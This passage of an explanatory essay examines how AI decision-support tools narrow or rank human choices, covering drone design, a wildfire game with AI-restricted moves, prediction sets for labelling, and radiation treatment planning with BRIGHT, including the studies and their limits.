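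The score treats every choice except the winner as equally wrong. In the sixteen-drone problem, the winner hovers for 238 seconds, lifts 241 kg and costs $1,584. People who saw both pictures and data most often chose a conventional drone that hovers for 194 seconds, lifts 154 kg and costs $806. Someone on a budget could prefer it. Equal weights also favor the stronger drone, because half the total weight goes to thrust and effective lift, which both measure lifting power.

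With equal weights, TOPSIS on the Pareto front of that set scores the winner 0.69 and the conventional drone 0.55. If cost counts double, the conventional drone leads 0.61 to 0.53. If TOPSIS also includes the dominated drones, the conventional drone overtakes the winner only when cost counts about 2.3 times as much.

Dominance offers a test that needs no weights. Applied to the four scored criteria, it gives these results for all 160 participants:

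| Drones in set | Dominated drones | Chose one from pictures | From data | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 89% | 3% | 36% |
| 8 | 2 | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| 16 | 9 | 70% | 18% | 25% |

Pictures alone look just as bad on this test, but pictures with data look less bad. With eight drones, 70% of people missed the winner, but only 4% chose a dominated drone. Most of the others who missed it chose a different trade-off, which counted as an error under the equal weights.

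Choices on the two-drone problem are harder to excuse, because more than a third of the people who saw both formats chose a drone that was worse on every scored criterion. Only something outside the score could justify that. But according to the brief, the designs might not work in real life, and people should consider factors that the AI had not simulated. The wildfire brief also required steady flight in crosswinds, which had no column in the table. Following these instructions could therefore lower people's accuracy.

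The students' doubts about the simulator were also reasonable. One student wrote of a drone with excellent figures, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". The sixteen-drone winner has a published maximum thrust of about 1,001 newtons, enough to hold up roughly 102 kg, but a published maximum lift of 241 kg. The conventional drone's figures have the same mismatch. The two measures may rest on different assumptions, but an engineer would want to know which one to believe before building either drone.

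Some of the reasons people gave deserve more weight than others. One student ruled out lopsided drones because symmetry seemed important for hover time, but the simulator had already calculated hover time for every drone. Another thought lopsided drones would need specialised parts and cost more to maintain, which no column covered. A picture can add information about parts and maintenance, but the simulator's figures are a better source for hover time.

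The four aerospace professionals changed their minds the most when pictures were added. From data alone, all four found the best of two drones and three found the best of eight. With pictures, one found the best of two and none found the best of eight. One professional had recognised the top-scoring drone of the eight from the data, but rejected it as impractical after seeing its shape. Four people are too few to tell whether experience had biased their judgement or improved it. Building and flying the rejected drone would settle the question, but the simulator cannot, because the professionals were objecting to what it left out.

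## Limiting the allowed moves in a wildfire game

People in the drone experiment could pick any design, and some picked dominated ones. A curator could prevent such mistakes by blocking poor options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this in a game about fighting a forest fire. An AI scores every possible move, and the player can choose only from moves that score close to the best one.

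The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. The number of trees drawn on a healthy tile shows how easily it catches fire. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, while the other fires may spread to healthy tiles next to them. A fire left alone burns out after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left. A player can ignore a fire surrounded by burnt ground, but a fire beside a dense stand of trees may spread a long way.

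The AI is a neural network that learned by playing 150,000 games without a human partner. For each burning tile, it estimates how much forest will burn if the player puts out that fire now and plays well afterwards.

### How the margin works

The system rescales the AI's estimates so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then allows every action that scores within a margin ε (epsilon) of the best. Straitouri and colleagues call the allowed actions an action set. For example, if five tiles are burning and their scaled scores are 1.00, 0.94, 0.91, 0.40 and 0, a margin of 0.1 allows the first three.

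| ε | Lowest score allowed | Actions in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

With ε at 0, the player can only carry out the AI's decision. With ε at 1, the player is on their own.

In the full rule, the system also adds a small random term, *W*, to every score except the best. It uses the same *W* for all of them on a given turn, and allows an action with scaled score *q* if *q* + *W* ≥ 1 − ε. *W* is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it can add actions to the set but never remove any. In the example with ε = 0.05, the second action is allowed when *W* is at least 0.01, which happens on about 32% of turns. The third is allowed only when *W* is at least 0.04, which almost never happens.

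The random term makes it easier to find a good ε. Without it, the second action would switch from never allowed to always allowed at ε = 0.06, so results just below that value might not predict results just above it. With the random term, the chance of allowing that action rises from about 5% at ε = 0.04 to 32% at 0.05 and 100% at 0.06. Straitouri and colleagues prove that the average result then changes smoothly with ε, so games played at one value also help estimate results at nearby values.

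Because the scores are rescaled, a terrible option can make the system allow more of the decent ones, much as adding a bad drone can change a TOPSIS ranking. If the two worst fires in the example were not burning, the remaining scores would become 1.00, 0.33 and 0, and a margin of 0.10 would leave one action instead of three. When all the actions are about equally good, the rescaling stretches trivial differences to fill the whole scale, so the system may forbid harmless choices.

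### Searching for the best margin

If ε is too small, players cannot correct the AI's mistakes. If it is too large, they can make bad mistakes of their own. The best value depends on how people actually play, so the search algorithm has to learn it from games:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play several games at the midpoint of each.
2. Drop any interval whose average result is too far below the best average.
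3. Cut the remaining intervals in half and test the new midpoints, with more games at each.
4. Repeat until the budget of games runs out, then return the midpoint with the best average.

An interval is "too far below" if the gap exceeds (2 + *L*/2) times the interval's length, where *L* is the assumed maximum rate at which the result changes with ε. The 2 allows for measurement error in the two averages, and the *L*/2 allows for a better value of ε at the edge of the interval, half a length from the midpoint people tested.

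Here is an invented search with *L* = 20, so that the allowance is 12 times the length:

| Round | Interval length | Allowance | Average healthy tiles at each midpoint | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 64 at 0.25; 55 at 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 66 at 0.125; 62 at 0.375 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 65.5 at 0.0625; 65 at 0.1875 | 0 to 0.25 |

After the second round, the search runs no more games with values above 0.25. In the third round, the two averages are too close for the search to rule out either interval, so it keeps both and divides them into smaller ones.

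Straitouri and colleagues tested the algorithm on games they had already recorded, not on live players. For the same number of games, it came closer to the best ε than a search that divided the games equally among 100 values of ε. One run they describe had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played, so it must have reused some recorded results.

Because the method needs so much data, it suits decisions that come up thousands of times and have results that can be measured soon afterwards. A town chooses a flood plan once and may wait decades for a flood to test it. Its curator could still show only the plans that score within 0.1 of the best, but would have no evidence that 0.1 was the right margin.

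### What happened in 16,000 games

The researchers recruited 1,600 participants online. After a short tutorial, each played ten games, for a total of 16,000 games, with 400 for each value of ε. The top tenth of players earned double pay. Fires that the system had ruled out appeared faded on the map, so players could see them but not click on them.

The best values of ε were between 0.08 and 0.12. In that range, people using the system earned an average reward 29.65% better than people playing without the AI and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. Each tile that catches fire lowers the reward, with later fires counting slightly less, so the percentages roughly measure how much less forest burned. If people alone lost 40 tiles, the AI alone would lose about 28.8 and people using the system about 28.1. Letting the AI play alone would therefore save about 11.2 tiles, compared with 11.9 for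 people using the system.

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) notes that human-AI pairs usually beat the person alone but often fail to beat the better of the two. By that standard, 2.31% is a respectable result.

The system's design makes it unlikely to do worse than the better of the AI and the person playing alone. Setting ε = 0 almost reproduces the AI's play and ε = 1 reproduces the person's, so the best value in that range does at least as well on average as either, provided that the search finds it. To do better than both, players must improve on the AI's choice more often than they make it worse.

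It is less clear what the players were correcting. Straitouri and colleagues motivate the system with cases in which the person knows something the AI doesn't, such as a doctor who has talked with the patient. But in the game, the AI receives the same board the player sees. More likely, the AI's estimates are slightly wrong, and players can sometimes tell which of several closely scored fires is the dangerous one. The researchers leave open what determines the size of the gain. It would help to compare the players with a computer that picks at random from the same action sets, since any advantage they had over it would have to come from their judgement.

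The gain over the AI is small partly because the action set contains only moves the AI rates about equally. Unless those ratings are badly wrong, even a perfect player can gain only a little by choosing among them, and real players sometimes choose a worse one.

The true gain may be smaller still. The researchers picked the best range of ε after seeing the results for every value, which usually overstates the gain. The difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but testing a new group of players at ε = 0.1 would give a more reliable estimate. This selection effect could hardly explain the 29.65% gain over people alone, but that gain was measured in a toy game with people who had just learned it. Experienced firefighters might play much better without help, leaving less room for improvement.

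### Choosing from a set of likely labels

The idea of restricting choices came from classification, in which a person has to pick the correct label for something, such as the animal in a photograph or the disease in a scan. In most systems, the AI suggests one label and the person decides whether to accept it. This requires the person to know when to trust the AI, and people are often bad at that. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed giving the person a list of likely labels, called a prediction set, and requiring them to choose from it.

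They built the lists with conformal prediction, a method for controlling how often a set leaves out the true label. It takes a classifier, an AI that scores every possible label from 0 to 1, and a calibration set of *m* examples whose true labels are known. It then works as follows:

1. Choose α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label.
2. Look up the score that the classifier gave to the true label of each calibration example, and rank these scores from highest to lowest.
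3. Take the score in position (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For each new case, include every label that scores at least the cutoff.

Suppose nine calibration photos have true-label scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.10. For α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.40. If the classifier scores a new photo 0.48 for dog, 0.41 for cat and 0.08 for bear, the person chooses between dog and cat. If it scores another photo 0.95 for truck, truck is the only label the person can choose.

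On average, sets built this way contain the true label at least 80% of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets tend to be longer. The guarantee requires new photos to come from the same source as the calibration photos. The wildfire game has no such guarantee. Nobody knows the right move on each turn, so the researchers could not count how often the action set left it out and had to judge ε by the final score.

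The 2022 paper tested prediction sets only in simulation, assuming that when a set removes some labels, people divide their choices among the rest in the same proportions as before. For example, if people correctly label a dog 60% of the time, and call it a cat 20% of the time and a bear 20%, removing "bear" should raise their accuracy to 75%. Under this assumption, the system cut experts' errors by about 80%. But real people might react differently to a shorter list.

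Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) then ran the experiment in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who labelled 1,200 blurred or distorted photos from 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. People on their own were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8%. When the set of allowed labels contained the true one, people did better with smaller sets, except on the easiest photos. Some of this improvement is automatic, since a person who is only allowed to choose the true label cannot get it wrong.

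At every competitive setting of α, people were more accurate in a strict version, where they had to pick from the set, than in a lenient version, where they could also click "Other" and name any label. This is surprising because only the lenient version let people answer correctly when the set lacked the right label.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people using the lenient version chose the right answer from outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was in the set. Some of those wrong answers would have occurred in the strict version too, so this comparison doesn't show how many errors the leniency caused. But overall accuracy, which reflects all gains and losses, was higher in the strict version. The participants were members of the public labelling photos, however, and a specialist may have better reasons for clicking "Other".

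The set of labels that helps a person most may not be the classifier's top-ranked ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) presents a method that estimates how well the person would do with different sets and searches for a good one. By that estimate, its sets are always at least as good as those from conformal prediction.

### When the set removes the right answer

A rise in average accuracy can conceal new mistakes. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 76 of 100 patients correctly without help and 86 with a prediction set. The set may have corrected ten diagnoses and caused no new errors. Or it may have corrected fifteen and caused five new errors by leaving out the right answer, and those five patients could reasonably complain even though the overall accuracy is the same.

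*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses the term "counterfactual harm" for cases where a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Measuring it directly would require the same person to see the same case for the first time twice, once with the system and once without.

They avoid this problem by assuming that a person who can pick the right label from a long set can also pick it from a shorter set that still contains it. Under this assumption, the system does harm only when the person would have been right alone and the set leaves out the true label. A hospital could therefore estimate the harm before using the system, by comparing doctors' unaided diagnoses with the sets that the system would have shown them.

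The same comparison can limit the harm. Suppose a hospital has *n* past cases, and a given setting would have harmed *h* of them. The method accepts the setting only if (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no larger than the chosen limit. With 99 past cases, it allows up to four harmed cases at a limit of 5%, and none at a limit of 1%. The 1 added to the top and bottom of the fraction is a safety margin, because the past cases are only a sample.

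Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to people's answers about distorted photos. Every setting that removed any labels caused some harm, though the harm usually stayed within the set limit. But with a limit of 1%, the most accurate settings exceeded it, so a designer had to give up some accuracy to reduce the harm. A curator who tunes a system only for average results will therefore tend to accept more harm than necessary.

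The guarantee depends on an assumption that no experiment can fully check. Experiments can check a weaker assumption about averages, but it gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one. The method also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, although in medicine, mistaking one harmless rash for another matters much less than missing a cancer.

The wildfire experiment measured average rewards, so it does not show how often the system faded out a fire that a player would have been right to fight. Players could at least see the faded fires, whereas a doctor given a list of three diseases may never think of a fourth that the system left out.

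One remedy is to ask the person first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person proposes a set of possible answers and the AI refines it, with a limit on how often the AI may remove a right answer the person had included. A designer can also provide an off switch. In their 2022 paper, Straitouri and colleagues compared their system to the automatic controls that restrict pilots in normal flight, and added that experts should be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. An off switch is compatible with the results on the "Other" button, which people could press on every photo, as long as experts use the switch only in real emergencies.

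### Pointing at a decision instead

An AI can also help without removing any options. It can recommend one and leave the rest open, as some tools for choosing drug insurance do, or it can warn that a decision matters. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in chess, where computers play far better than people and can measure the quality of every move.

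About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it flagged the same moments as important but suggested no move (an "attention signal"). Players also played some games without help.

Both signals led to better results than no help. Action signals, which show players the AI's move, improved the immediate move more. But players then made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves, which they had to find themselves. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect and suggest that following the AI's move interrupts a player's own thinking. A strong computer move may also lead to a position that the player would never have reached alone and does not understand. After an attention signal, players slowed down, found a better move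 than they would have without help, and kept playing better afterwards.

An action set falls between the two signals. With a tiny margin it is almost an action signal, while with a wide one the player still has to think. The wildfire experiment could not detect an uncharted waters effect within a supported game, because the system narrowed the choice on every turn, so players never had to continue alone. Firefighters would have to continue alone if their system failed halfway through a fire. It would be fairly easy to test for the effect by switching off the action sets in the middle of a game and comparing the remaining turns with those of people who had played unaided from the start.

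In the chess experiment, attention signals alone gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players gained less from attention signals, because knowing that a move is critical is not much use to someone who cannot find a good one. Attention signals also take time to act on. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, who needs an instruction.

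A flood council has more time than a pilot and may include someone who knows the town well. If the AI flagged the fifty extra homes in plan F for a closer look, that person might recognise one of them as the hospital. If the AI had instead excluded F for scoring too far below the best plan, the same person could not have chosen the plan that protected the hospital, even knowing where it was.

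## Comparing AI-generated radiation treatment plans

Brachytherapy treats cancer with a radioactive source placed inside the tumour or beside it. In the version discussed here, doctors insert hollow needles or a larger applicator, and a machine moves a small source through them, stopping at a series of positions. The longer the source stays in one place, the more radiation the surrounding tissue receives, so a treatment plan is mainly a list of how long the source stops at each position. Dickhoff, Scholman and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping your best options open with AI-based treatment planning*, give a range of roughly 60 to more than 400 possible positions, which makes adjusting a plan by hand slow.

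A cervical tumour lies close to the bladder, rectum and bowel, so a higher dose to the tumour usually means a higher dose to these healthy organs. Too low a dose may leave cancer cells alive, but raising it may damage an organ. The right balance depends on the patient, for instance on the tumour's size and whether a nearby organ has had radiation before.

BRIGHT, a planning program developed by Dutch hospitals and the research institute CWI, leaves that balance to the doctors. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a few hundred rough plans, keeps the better ones, makes variations of them and repeats the process. Within minutes it produces up to several hundred plans that approximate the Pareto front, ranging from those that best spare the organs to those that give the tumour the most radiation. ERCIM News' *Artificial intelligence by CWI and Amsterdam UMC proposes the best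 radiation treatment* compares the program to a route planner.

### Eleven aims and two scores

*Towards artificial intelligence-based automated treatment planning in clinical practice* (Barten, Pieters and colleagues, 2023) describes how BRIGHT scores a plan for prostate cancer. Of the eleven aims in the hospital's protocol, three concern coverage (enough dose to the target) and eight concern sparing (not too much dose to the organs or to hot spots in the prostate). The usual measure for an organ is the lowest dose, in gray (Gy), within its most heavily irradiated 2 cm³.

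BRIGHT converts each result into a margin. For a sparing aim, the margin is the distance below the limit divided by the limit. For a coverage aim, it is the distance above the aim divided by the distance from the aim to a maximum, which is 100% for volumes and 19.5 Gy for doses. These are six of the eleven margins for the plan that the first patient received:

| Aim | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
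| Coverage: over 95% of the prostate gets 15 Gy | 97.2% | 0.44 |
| Coverage: over 95% of the base of the seminal vesicles gets 11 Gy | 98.0% | 0.60 |
| Coverage: 90% of the prostate gets over 15 Gy | 16.8 Gy | 0.40 |
| Sparing: hottest 2 cm³ of the bladder, under 12 Gy | 11.7 Gy | 0.03 |
| Sparing: hottest 2 cm³ of the rectum, under 9.5 Gy | 9.3 Gy | 0.02 |
| Sparing: hottest 0.1 cm³ of the urethra, under 18 Gy | 17.8 Gy | 0.01 |

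The coverage score is the smallest coverage margin, 0.40, and the sparing score is the smallest sparing margin, 0.01. If both scores are positive, the plan therefore meets all eleven aims. But the sparing score here depends only on the urethra. A plan that gave the rectum half as much radiation and left the urethra unchanged would have the same sparing score. During the search, BRIGHT gives the other aims a very small weight so that they still have some effect.

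### The default plan

With hundreds of plans to choose from, the interface has to open on one of them. BRIGHT takes the lower of each plan's two scores and opens on the plan for which that number is highest. Here is the rule applied to three invented plans:

| Plan | Coverage score | Sparing score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.2** |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

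Plan 2 becomes the default. None of the three plans dominates another, and adding the scores would put plan 2 last, with 0.4 against 0.5 for each of the others. Under the rule, a large margin on one aim cannot make up for a small margin on the other. This is sensible when missing an aim matters more than exceeding one. Plan 3 spares healthy tissue well but gives the tumour too little radiation, and the rule keeps it from becoming the default.

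The default also depends on how the designers scale the scores. If they multiplied the sparing scores by three, plan 1 would have scores of 0.4 and 0.3, plan 2 would have 0.2 and 0.6, and plan 1 would become the default. The same plans would still meet all the aims, because multiplying by three doesn't change a score's sign. A plan is therefore "balanced" only on the chosen scale, and a margin of 0.1 for the tumour may not matter as much to a patient as a margin of 0.1 for the bladder.

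### From hundreds of dots to one plan

Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *End-user validation of BRIGHT with custom-developed graphical user interface*, built an interface for exploring the whole set. A treatment team uses it roughly as follows:

1. The team sees a graph with one dot per plan, running from high sparing at the top left to high coverage at the bottom right. The upper right quarter, where both scores are positive, is the "Golden Corner". If it has no dots, the team knows at once that it will have to give something up.
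2. The interface displays the default plan's radiation dose on the patient's scans from three directions. A table marks each aim as met, missed but within a looser limit, or missed altogether.
3. The team clicks on other dots, or moves down a list of plans in the same order while watching one slice of the scan.
4. It marks promising plans as favourites, which then appear as stars on the graph.
5. It compares two favourites side by side. A map between them is green where the right-hand plan delivers more radiation and purple where the left-hand plan does. A table below gives the results for each aim, with the better one in bold.
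6. If no plan is quite right, the team can change an aim or limit the stopping time at one position. BRIGHT then produces a new set in about 30 seconds and keeps the old one.

The graph works well as a first view because it shows whether this patient's anatomy allows a plan that meets every aim, which a single plan cannot show. The pairwise map then shows the detail that the two scores leave out. It is practical for a team to study one or two of these maps, but hardly hundreds.

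### The first 14 patients

BRIGHT's first users did not have most of this. Amsterdam UMC treated the first patient with a BRIGHT plan on 17 March 2020, and Barten and colleagues followed the first 14 prostate patients, up to October 2021. The doctors chose a few plans from the graph by their numbers alone. They could see where the radiation would go only after importing those plans into the hospital's approved software. The hospital worked this way until 2024.

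The doctors first picked five plans, but after three patients they cut the number to three because the extra two slowed them down without helping. Cutting the number was reasonable because importing the plans took a median of 11 minutes, but it is weak evidence of how many plans a doctor can compare when switching between them takes one click. A run could produce up to 1,000 plans, so the doctors might see the dose images for fewer than one in a hundred.

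BRIGHT found plans that met all eleven aims for every patient. Even so, the staff spent time adjusting the chosen plan by hand for 13 of the 14, often to remove hot spots. After the adjustments, four plans no longer met all the aims:

- For one patient, the staff discovered that the software had the position of a needle wrong, and they corrected the plan by hand because time was short.
- One patient had already had radiation to the rectum, so the doctors lowered the prescribed dose from 15 Gy to 13 Gy.
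- Two patients had needles in poor positions for treating the base of the seminal vesicles. The cancer had not spread there, so the doctors accepted a lower dose in exchange for less harm to healthy tissue.

In the last three cases, the doctors had good reasons to choose plans outside the Golden Corner. The protocol's aims are written for a typical patient, and a curator who showed only plans that met every aim would have excluded the ones these doctors chose.

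The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether BRIGHT improved the plans or saved time. The median planning time was 42 minutes, including 5 for the computer's search and 4 for picking plans from the graph. Five earlier sessions without BRIGHT had a median of 33 minutes, but that excluded approval and final checks. Barten and colleagues estimate that planning could take 16 minutes without imports or manual adjustments.

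### A blinded test on ten cervical cancer cases

The newer interface got a more demanding test in Leiden. A radiation oncologist, a medical physicist and a radiation therapy technologist used BRIGHT to make new treatment plans for ten women the hospital had already treated. They saw the patients' clinical information but not the original plans. At least five weeks later, four radiation oncologists compared each patient's new and original plans without knowing which was which.

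The oncologists disagreed about five of the ten patients and met to settle on a choice. They preferred the BRIGHT plan for eight patients, and thought the difference could matter medically for four of those. They preferred the original plan for the other two, but did not think the difference mattered medically for either. Nine of the BRIGHT plans met every aim in the protocol, including four for patients whose original plans had not.

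The three planners also filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored out of 100. The average was 83.3, which researchers label "excellent". The lowest score, 77.5, came from the technologist. Technologists make the plans by hand in that department, and some staff said choosing from a finished set might make their work less enjoyable.

Eight out of ten is encouraging but imprecise. If the oncologists had chosen at random, BRIGHT would still have won at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 44% to 97%. The usability score from three people is even weaker evidence, particularly since they worked in the department that had helped refine the interface. Elekta, which makes brachytherapy equipment, helped fund the study.

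Small studies like these can show that a team can use the tool in a realistic amount of time. They can also uncover unexpected problems, but they can't reliably rule them out. A fault that affects one patient in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing among ten patients. The test also didn't measure whether anyone would have lived longer or had fewer side effects, because nobody received the new plans.

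The test also doesn't show how much the team gained from having hundreds of plans. It compared the whole BRIGHT process with planning by hand, so better optimisation alone could explain the result. In their 2024 paper, Dickhoff and colleagues took the default plan for each treatment of 36 previously treated cervical cancer patients, with no human choice. The defaults met all the protocol's aims for about 84% of patients, compared with 47% for the plans the hospital had used. BRIGHT optimises these same measures, so the comparison does not prove that the defaults were clinically better. But it suggests that a good part of BRIGHT's advantage may be available without navigation. Including a third group of untouched default plans in the blinded test would have helped to separate the effect of better optimisation from the effect of choosing among many plans.

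There is some evidence that the choice itself mattered. In four of the ten cases, the planners said information about the patient affected which plan they chose. For example, a large remaining tumour could lead them to pick a plan with more coverage.

Case 5 was such a patient, and the process failed. The oncologists preferred the original plan because it gave the tumour a higher total dose, 92.7 Gy instead of 90.7. BRIGHT had produced a plan that beat the original on every aim, and no curator had removed it, but the planners never moved far enough towards the high-coverage end of the graph to find it. Dickhoff and colleagues suggest that the navigation may need improvement or practice, or that the planners' standards varied from day to day. The default starting point, near the middle, may also have contributed, but the study did not vary it.

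Side-by-side comparison may also change what people find acceptable. After comparing each pair of plans, the oncologists judged each plan separately. They rejected the original plans in 10 of 40 judgements, although the hospital had treated patients with all of them, and the BRIGHT plans in 3 of 40. Having just seen a better plan may have made them harsher on the worse one. That is useful if it raises standards, but it makes the acceptance rates a poor measure of how good each plan was on its own.

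### What the scores leave out

The planners' main complaint was that many of BRIGHT's plans differed only slightly. They also found that the radiation pattern sometimes changed abruptly from one plan to the next. Both problems can occur together because two plans with nearly the same scores can still irradiate different tissue.

In an organ with four 1 cm³ blocks in a row, one plan might deliver 6, 5, 2 and 1 Gy from left to right, and another 1, 2, 5 and 6 Gy. The plans score the same on the lowest dose in the hottest 2 cm³, which is 5 Gy in both. But if the left side has already had radiation, the second plan is safer.

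Dickhoff and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens with real anatomy. They ran BRIGHT five times for each patient, and after the first run they rewarded plans for differing from those already selected. To measure the difference between two plans, they compared the dose at every point in the body region, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. In the example with four blocks, this gives √(25 + 9 + 9 + 25), or about 8.2, for two plans with the same usual scores. In one cervical case they found two plans that both gave 5.1 Gy to the bladder, 2.2 Gy to the rectum and 4.2 Gy to the sigmoid colon on the protocol's measures. The two plans used different positions in different needles, so a curator who removed one as a duplicate would have taken away a real choice.

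A plan can meet every aim and still be unusable if an important criterion is missing. When the researchers first applied BRIGHT to cervical cancer, they used only the aims of EMBRACE-II, an international protocol, and clinicians rejected the plans because of the shape of the radiation pattern. Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *The versatility of evolutionary intelligent tri‐objective treatment planning for cervical cancer brachytherapy*, therefore added a third score. One of its aims is that less than 0.1% of a certain zone of normal tissue should receive the full dose.

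A hospital can also use the third version to control hot spots, which clinicians used to judge by eye. The software links neighbouring points that receive more than 250% of the prescribed dose into regions. It allows only one such region, not counting those smaller than 0.125 cm³.

The first two scores exclude the new aims. An earlier version included them, which made it harder to tell whether a plan met the international protocol. Separating them also reflects the evidence more accurately, because some of the new aims come from local habit. For example, clinicians often want the radiation to form a pear shape around the applicator. They have treated patients successfully this way for decades, but no clinical study has directly shown that a pear is better than other shapes.

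Adding a third score also let more plans onto the Pareto front, including many that gained a trivial amount on one score and lost a great deal on another. The researchers removed these by allowing a tolerance of 0.002 on coverage, 0.002 on sparing and 0.01 on the added aims. Suppose one plan scores 0.200, 0.100 and 0.50, and another scores 0.201, 0.101 and 0.30. Neither dominates the other. But with the tolerance added, the first plan's scores become 0.202, 0.102 and 0.51, which beat the second plan's on all three, so the software drops the second plan.

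This is a sensible way to shorten a list as long as the small advantage is as unimportant as it looks, but flood plan F's fifty extra homes mattered more than they seemed to.

Adding new criteria will not make the list complete. In case 1 of the blinded test, some oncologists criticised the BRIGHT plan because much of the dose came from a needle near the sigmoid colon. The colon moves, so a plan that spares it on the day of the scan may not spare it later. Barten and colleagues found that doctors wanted aims for the visible tumour and for hot spots near organs, which the prostate protocol lacked. In both studies, doctors discovered what was missing when they saw something they objected to in the dose images. A system that records why clinicians adjust or reject plans can turn the common objections into criteria, but it will still miss problems that first appear in an unusual patient.

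### The case for a single plan

Dickhoff and colleagues acknowledge that some clinicians prefer programs that produce one plan rather than hundreds, because these are simpler and faster, and that such programs have also outperformed planning by hand. If the plans near the default are all about equally good, exploring them takes time the team could spend checking one plan properly.

In *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took this approach for prostate radiotherapy delivered from outside the body. Their software computes a set of Pareto plans, but nobody navigates the set. Instead, it takes the plan that gives every goal equal emphasis, refines it and passes it to a dosimetrist, a specialist in planning radiation doses. Four dosimetrists each rated ten of these plans. Of the 40 ratings, 33 were "acceptable", but only 10 of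 the 40 were "use as is".

In a later pilot with 41 patients, dosimetrists spent a median of ten minutes improving each plan, and doctors eventually approved them all. The dosimetrists most often had to move hot spots out of organs such as the bladder and rectum, because the software does not control where hot spots fall. So the software left out a criterion that mattered, as BRIGHT did in its early plans. The dosimetrists could quickly fix the single plan they were given, but they could not see whether one of the discarded plans already had its hot spots in a better place.

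More control does not always lead doctors to a plan they like better, either. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), doctors explored a Pareto front with one slider for each goal, about 9 for a prostate case and 15 for a brain tumour. Moving a slider blended plans that the software had already computed, so the dose image changed at once. Two weeks later, the doctors compared their own plans with the ones dosimetrists had originally made for the same patients, without knowing which was which.

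| Cases and judge | Preferred the doctor's plan | Preferred the original plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 brain tumours, planning doctor | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 prostate cancers, planning doctor | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 prostate cancers, second doctor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The doctors also had little training with the sliders, while the dosimetrists used similar software every day, so the study compares two kinds of navigator, not planning with and without navigation. Still, the results count somewhat against the idea that a doctor who can explore every trade-off will settle on a personal favourite. On the prostate cases, the planning doctor mostly preferred someone else's plan, while a colleague leaned towards the planning doctor's. Müller and colleagues did find that the doctors understood the trade-offs better and that the dosimetrists'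 workload fell.

A single plan is probably enough for many routine patients if someone checks the images. The other plans are most worth keeping for patients whose needs differ from the protocol, such as the man with previous radiation to the rectum. A hospital can serve both groups by showing a good default plan first and keeping the others available, although case 5 shows that people may not look at them.

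### From 210 plans to four

Another compromise is to compute a large set and show a few plans that differ from one another. Cassimiro, Jones and colleagues, in *A Decision-Support Framework for Structuring and Reducing Large Multi-Objective Solution Sets*, developed such a method for proton therapy, which aims beams of protons at the tumour from outside the body. They applied it to 20 head and neck cancer cases from a public dataset, in four stages:

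1. Solve the planning problem about 210 times, changing how much weight each goal gets.
2. Remove the plans that break a limit for a critical organ or give the tumour too little.
3. Score the rest on the tumour, the critical organs and other healthy tissue, and remove dominated plans. A fourth score, robustness, measures how stable a plan is when the weights change.
4. Group the remaining plans into clusters with similar scores, and show the plan nearest the centre of each cluster.

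| Stage | Median of 20 patients | Patient P01 |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | 210 | 210 |
| Left after the limits | 41.5 | 192 |
| Left after removing dominated plans | 4 | 14 |
| Shown | 4 | 4 |

The limits and the dominance test did nearly all of the filtering. For at least half the patients, they left four or fewer plans before clustering began. Clustering mattered for patients like P01, for whom 14 plans remained and had to be reduced to four.

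The method starts with every plan in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Under Ward's method, it picks the pair whose merger least increases the total squared distance between plans and their cluster centres. Merging clusters of *a* and *b* plans whose centres are a distance *d* apart increases this total by *ab*/(*a* + *b*) × *d*². For two clusters of four plans at a distance of 0.2, the increase is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. For a single plan at the same distance from a cluster of four, it is only 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032. The method will therefore merge a lone, unusual plan into a cluster before it merges two larger clusters that are equally far apart.

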